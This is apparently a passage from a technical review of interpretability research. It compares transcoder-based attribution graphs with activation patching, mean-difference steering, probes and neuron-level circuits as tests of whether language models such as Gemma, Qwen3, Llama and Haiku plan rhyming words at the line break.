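Attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns, so they can also miss a mechanism that acts through those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", to features on the token after that letter in the question, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

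In Qwen-3, the rhyme seems to depend on attention heads that attend to the first line from near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen redirected a few heads and found that rhyming got worse. Lindsey and colleagues report no such test for Haiku's poems. Haiku could normally use the same mechanism, even though injecting "green" at the line break can override it. The decisive test would block attention from the second line to the words of the first but leave the line break accessible. If Haiku still wrote "rabbit", the line break must already contain enough information to produce it, though this might be only the rhyme sound and not the word itself.

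Many weak features could also supply the missing 3 units in the opening example. If 30 features contributed 0.1 units each, zeroing any one of them would lower the score of "rabbit" by only 2.5%. Researchers might not see such features. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, computed graphs from only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt. Li's results suggest that weak contributors can also be unstable. Li rebuilt one autoencoder's graph from the graph of another autoencoder with a different random start. The reconstruction scored 0.85 using all of the second autoencoder's features and 0.47 using only its active ones. Most of the loss came from features that had narrowly missed being active.

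Rhymes may well work this way in some models. Lindsey and colleagues found that models predicting a rhyme for "bent" used features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for "-ent" itself. They don't know whether the original models combine these imperfect clues or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature. Zeroing the whole set would show how much it matters, but not which explanation is correct, because the features contribute through the same decoder directions in either case. Splitting would be less likely if transcoders with different sizes and random starts agreed. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Hanna and Ameisen report that comparison for rhymes.

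Inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. Similarly, the model could produce one rhyme because it has suppressed the alternatives, whose features would then be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing prompts that differ in the relevant respect. For rhyme, this would mean comparing pairs of poems that the model completes with different endings.

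Real models may also use several of these mechanisms at once. Suppose that a visible plan and a late rhyme lookup each give "rabbit" 4 units, and that "habit" has 2. Removing either mechanism leaves "rabbit" ahead, so each edit would seem to show that the mechanism it removed doesn't matter. Removing both would change the word. The scores are more informative than the word, because each removal lowers the score of "rabbit" by 4 even when the word stays the same. But if one mechanism becomes stronger when the other is missing, as attention heads seemed to do in the "Sally" example, the drop in score will be smaller than the removed mechanism's normal contribution, and only removing both will reveal that contribution.

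## Tests of planning that need no transcoder

Some tests of planning change the original model's whole internal state at one token without breaking it into features, so the edit includes whatever a transcoder would have left in its error term. Whether or not the rhyme changes, the result can't be due to a problem with a transcoder, such as reconstruction error or badly chosen features.

### Swapping a state or shifting it

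Activation patching swaps a state between two prompts that differ in one respect. Ma and Rui used pairs such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" line and save the residual stream at one position and layer, such as the line break at layer 33.
2. Run the model on the "fright" line, and overwrite the residual stream at the same position and layer with the saved vector.
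3. Let the model finish the couplet, and check which of the two words the new line rhymes with.

If the new line rhymes with "fear", the line break must have supplied that sound, because the text still contains "fright". If it rhymes with "fright", the model may be getting the sound from another position, or from the line break's earlier layers, which the swap did not change. Researchers can rule out the earlier layers by swapping the state at every layer. The saved state comes from the model itself, so researchers don't have to choose a steering strength.

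Steering with a mean-difference vector shifts the state instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + m\,(\bar h_2 - \bar h_1)$$

Here $\bar h_1$ is the average state at the chosen position over many first lines with the original rhyme, and $\bar h_2$ is the average over lines with the target rhyme. Averaging removes most of what varies from line to line, such as the subject, so the vector is more specific to the rhyme than a single swapped state. With $m = 1$, a state at the first average moves exactly to the second. Maar and colleagues used $m = 1.5$ in *What's the plan?* because it worked more consistently, so their edits overshoot the target by half the distance between the averages. This may produce a state that no ordinary text would.

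### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they had Claude write 105 first lines, then computed the vectors from 85 lines and tested them on the other 20. Each edit changed one layer at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and the model then wrote the whole second line. They kept the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhymes, so their main results are for the best case.

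The measure of forward planning was how often the second line ended in the target rhyme. With steering at the last word, most models reached the target about as often as they normally rhymed, and the exceptions were models that rhymed badly to begin with. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

An edit that successfully changes the last word is weak evidence that the model planned the word in advance, because the edit may change only the model's record of how the first line sounded. The same is true of the edits to sound features in Qwen3.

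Their test for backward planning is more demanding. They took the second line alone, deleted its last word, and had the unsteered model fill it in. For example, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If the wording leads up to the rhyme, the model should tend to supply "light" after "golden" without seeing the first line. Every model completed unsteered lines with their original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models supplied the new rhyme at close to the same rate.

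This is evidence that the edit changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. However, a vector for "-ight" may also encode some of the subject matter of lines ending in "night" and "light". The model might then write about darkness or the sky, which would make those words more likely even if it had not planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues replaced training lines when too many ended in the same word, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

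They also steered answers to questions, using 20 pairs of nouns in which one takes "an" and the other "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, steering near the end of the question changed the article in the expected direction. But when the question strongly suggested the other noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question about that noun would have.

A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested whether such an edit changes the planned answer or only the word before it. After "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the text, the model never answered "1", so the edit must have influenced the number directly, not just through the verb. This was one of the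 more successful prompts. Overall, steering changed the number only occasionally.

Comparisons between the 23 models are less reliable than the results within each one. Jacopin repeated the rhyme steering on three models, and the steering vectors had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same value of $m$ can therefore be a much stronger edit in one model than in another, unless their residual stream vectors differ in length by a similar factor.

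### Readable information and used information

Before patching, Ma and Rui trained probes, which are linear classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at different positions. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. On average, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone would allow.

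In couplets, the last word and the line break were much more informative than the tokens after them. The line break's advantage over the next token grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points of accuracy at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. The advantage was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. On this evidence alone, all three model families seem to prepare the rhyme at the line break.

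Patching gave different results. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui swapped the state at every layer. Each entry is based on 100 lines.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
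| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, a probe can predict the rhyme from the state at the line break, but changing that state has almost no effect on the rhyme the model writes. To see how this can happen, suppose the state consists of two numbers. The first marks the end of a line, and the second is +1 after "fright" and −1 after "fear". A probe that reads the second number predicts the rhyme perfectly, but if every later attention head reads only the first, swapping the second doesn't change the output. The models may have copied the last word's sound to the line break as a by-product of attending to that word.

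A probe may also pick up what any reader could infer from the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 2,000 stories to predict the types of upcoming events, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than chance at least four events ahead in all four models tested. But the next event was the only one for which they significantly outperformed both of the main text-only classifiers.

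Accurate probes didn't guarantee control there either. Gemma 4 31B had the most accurate probes of the four models, but in a pilot test, steering along a probe's direction did not reliably change the model's stories. The same method did change the mix of events in OLMo 3.1 32B's stories, at high strengths and with some loss of quality.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering in six Pythia models at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage. Adding the probe's direction to the state had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Xun reports that stronger edits didn't help, so weak steering alone probably doesn't explain the failures. But the best direction for reading a variable may not be the one that later layers respond to. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026),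 many of the features that a probe relied on did not seem to drive the model's behaviour. Patching is a fairer test of whether the model uses a state, because it changes every direction at once.

Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain middle-layer states in vision models that count objects changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore not good evidence that a position has no role.

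### The handoff in Gemma-3 27B

In Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers, the position where a swap works depends on the layer. Swapping the last word's state works well in the early layers but much less well from about layer 30. Swapping the line break's state begins to work around there, and the new rhyme peaks at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The line break copies the sound from the last word, so changing the last word's state after that point has much less effect on the rhyme.

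Ma and Rui traced most of the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads direct 95 to 99% of their attention to the last word. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's state and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the line break. Inserting those outputs into an otherwise unedited run switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Random sets of heads had no effect.

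The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48 to 78%. Steering with mean-difference vectors, tested on many more prompts, produced the same handoff and reached 85 to 95% at the line break. The swapped words were near-synonyms, such as "grief" and "pain" or "bliss" and "joy", so a change of subject can't easily explain the new rhyme. But the prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patching experiment provides little evidence about whether the plan shapes how a line begins.

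Ma and Rui note that the state at the line break might matter only when someone inserts an unusual one. An experiment by Maar and colleagues addresses this worry because it inserted nothing. They blocked Gemma-3 27B's attention to the last word, the line break, or both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked, but rhymed and planned well when either was still available. Information about the sound must have reached the line break before the block took effect, so the block presumably applied only to tokens in the second line.

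The unedited line break therefore contains enough information for the model to complete the rhyme, but the model can also complete the rhyme without using the line break. Someone who blocked only the line break might wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

Gemma 2 9B has a similar arrangement. Maar and colleagues steered it at the line break and found two attention heads that attend to both the last word of the first line and the line break. Giving only these two heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect on the next word in four couplets. The heads attend to those positions throughout the second line, but they influence the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. So even in a model where steering at the line break works, much of the line break's influence comes late in the second line.

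### Replacing the line break in Gemma 2 2B

Jacopin's edits at the line break with cross-layer transcoders had failed to change the rhyme, possibly because the features were wrong. To test this, Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Jacopin copied Gemma 2 2B's whole state at the next line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, and had the model write the fourth line.

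| Result, out of 1,260 lines | Unedited | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in the other poem's rhyme | 4 | 11 |
| Ends in the poem's own rhyme | 357 | 384 |
| Opens with the other poem's third-line ending | 4 | 33 |

The rise from 4 to 11 could be due to chance. The smallest rate the experiment could have detected was about 1.4%, or 18 of the 1,260 lines. Gemma rhymes only 28% of the time on these poems, so a swap that fully controlled the rhyme should produce the new ending in roughly 350 lines, about twenty times the detection limit.

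The two states differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so swapping them could have an effect. The swap made the next line more likely to open with the other poem's word. The state at the line break therefore contains information about the preceding word, but that information has little or no effect on the rhyme. In another control, Jacopin copied a state from a poem whose third line ended in a rhyming word, and the rate of correct rhymes did not change significantly.

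This result rules out a plan at the line break strong enough to override the rest of the text, at least for Gemma 2 2B on poems like these. The model could still represent the rhyme at the last word of the third line, which the swap left in place. It could also hold a copy at the line break that it would use if that word were unavailable, as Gemma-3 27B can.

The result can't be extended to Haiku. The same kind of swap had no effect in Gemma-3 12B and a large effect in Gemma-3 27B, so a negative result in one model doesn't predict the result even in a larger model of the same family. Haiku also comes from a different company, and nobody has published this test on it.

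### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Patching shows where information matters but not how the model computes with it. Tracing a circuit through the model's own neurons gives more detail and still avoids reconstruction error, because the original model computes those neurons' activations itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, using each neuron's activation before the MLP's final linear map. Circuits built from the MLP's outputs after that map had to be about 100 times larger.

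Their main test was subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured the remaining logit difference $m$ between the two verbs:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the unedited model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all neurons set to their average values. If those two give differences of 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. A second test averaged only the neurons inside the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0. This directly checks for hidden alternatives, because a mechanism outside the circuit could keep the score up. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

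The method for finding these neurons freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as attribution graphs do, but Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model without freezing anything.

They also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Steering five of the six groups changed the answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The match is encouraging but less striking than it sounds, because they chose the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to look for.

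Neurons are also harder to interpret. In an addition task, one neuron's influence almost perfectly identified sums ending in 1, but its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, automates the grouping and description of neurons. Neither study traces a rhyme, so neuron circuits support circuit tracing in general more than any particular claim about planning.

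### Agreement and conflict with the transcoder studies

The evidence with and without transcoders agrees best on Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders and concluded that the model retrieves the rhyming sound from the end of the first line shortly before using it. Ma and Rui used no features and found that that line's last word controls the rhyme, while the line break has almost no effect. This pattern is therefore very unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, transcoder edits at the line break failed, and the whole-state swap makes it less likely that missing features were the reason.

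Sparse autoencoder features also match the steering results in two models. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a couplet's first line, but not after its second, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and steering there doesn't work.

The studies seem to conflict over backward planning in Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen found that the wording of a steered line made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did, while Maar and colleagues found that steered wording did lead to the new rhyme. The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model supplied the last word. This already pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so the wording could have less effect. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering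 and the first line, so only the wording could influence the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive to small adaptations, but also to changes of subject unrelated to planning.

For Haiku, the main question is whether the state at the line break represents a particular word. A swap transfers the whole state, so it can't show whether that state contains a planned word, a rhyming sound or a list of candidates. Maar and colleagues tried to isolate the word by steering between "night" and "light", which have the same rhyme, after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of either word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges only in larger models.

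In Haiku, by contrast, an injected word ended 70% of the lines in a sample of poems, including lines where it broke the rhyme. The Gemma-3 27B result shows that a language model can route a rhyme through the line break, which makes it more plausible that the line break affects the rhyme in Haiku too. It is much weaker evidence that Haiku has already chosen "rabbit" at that point.
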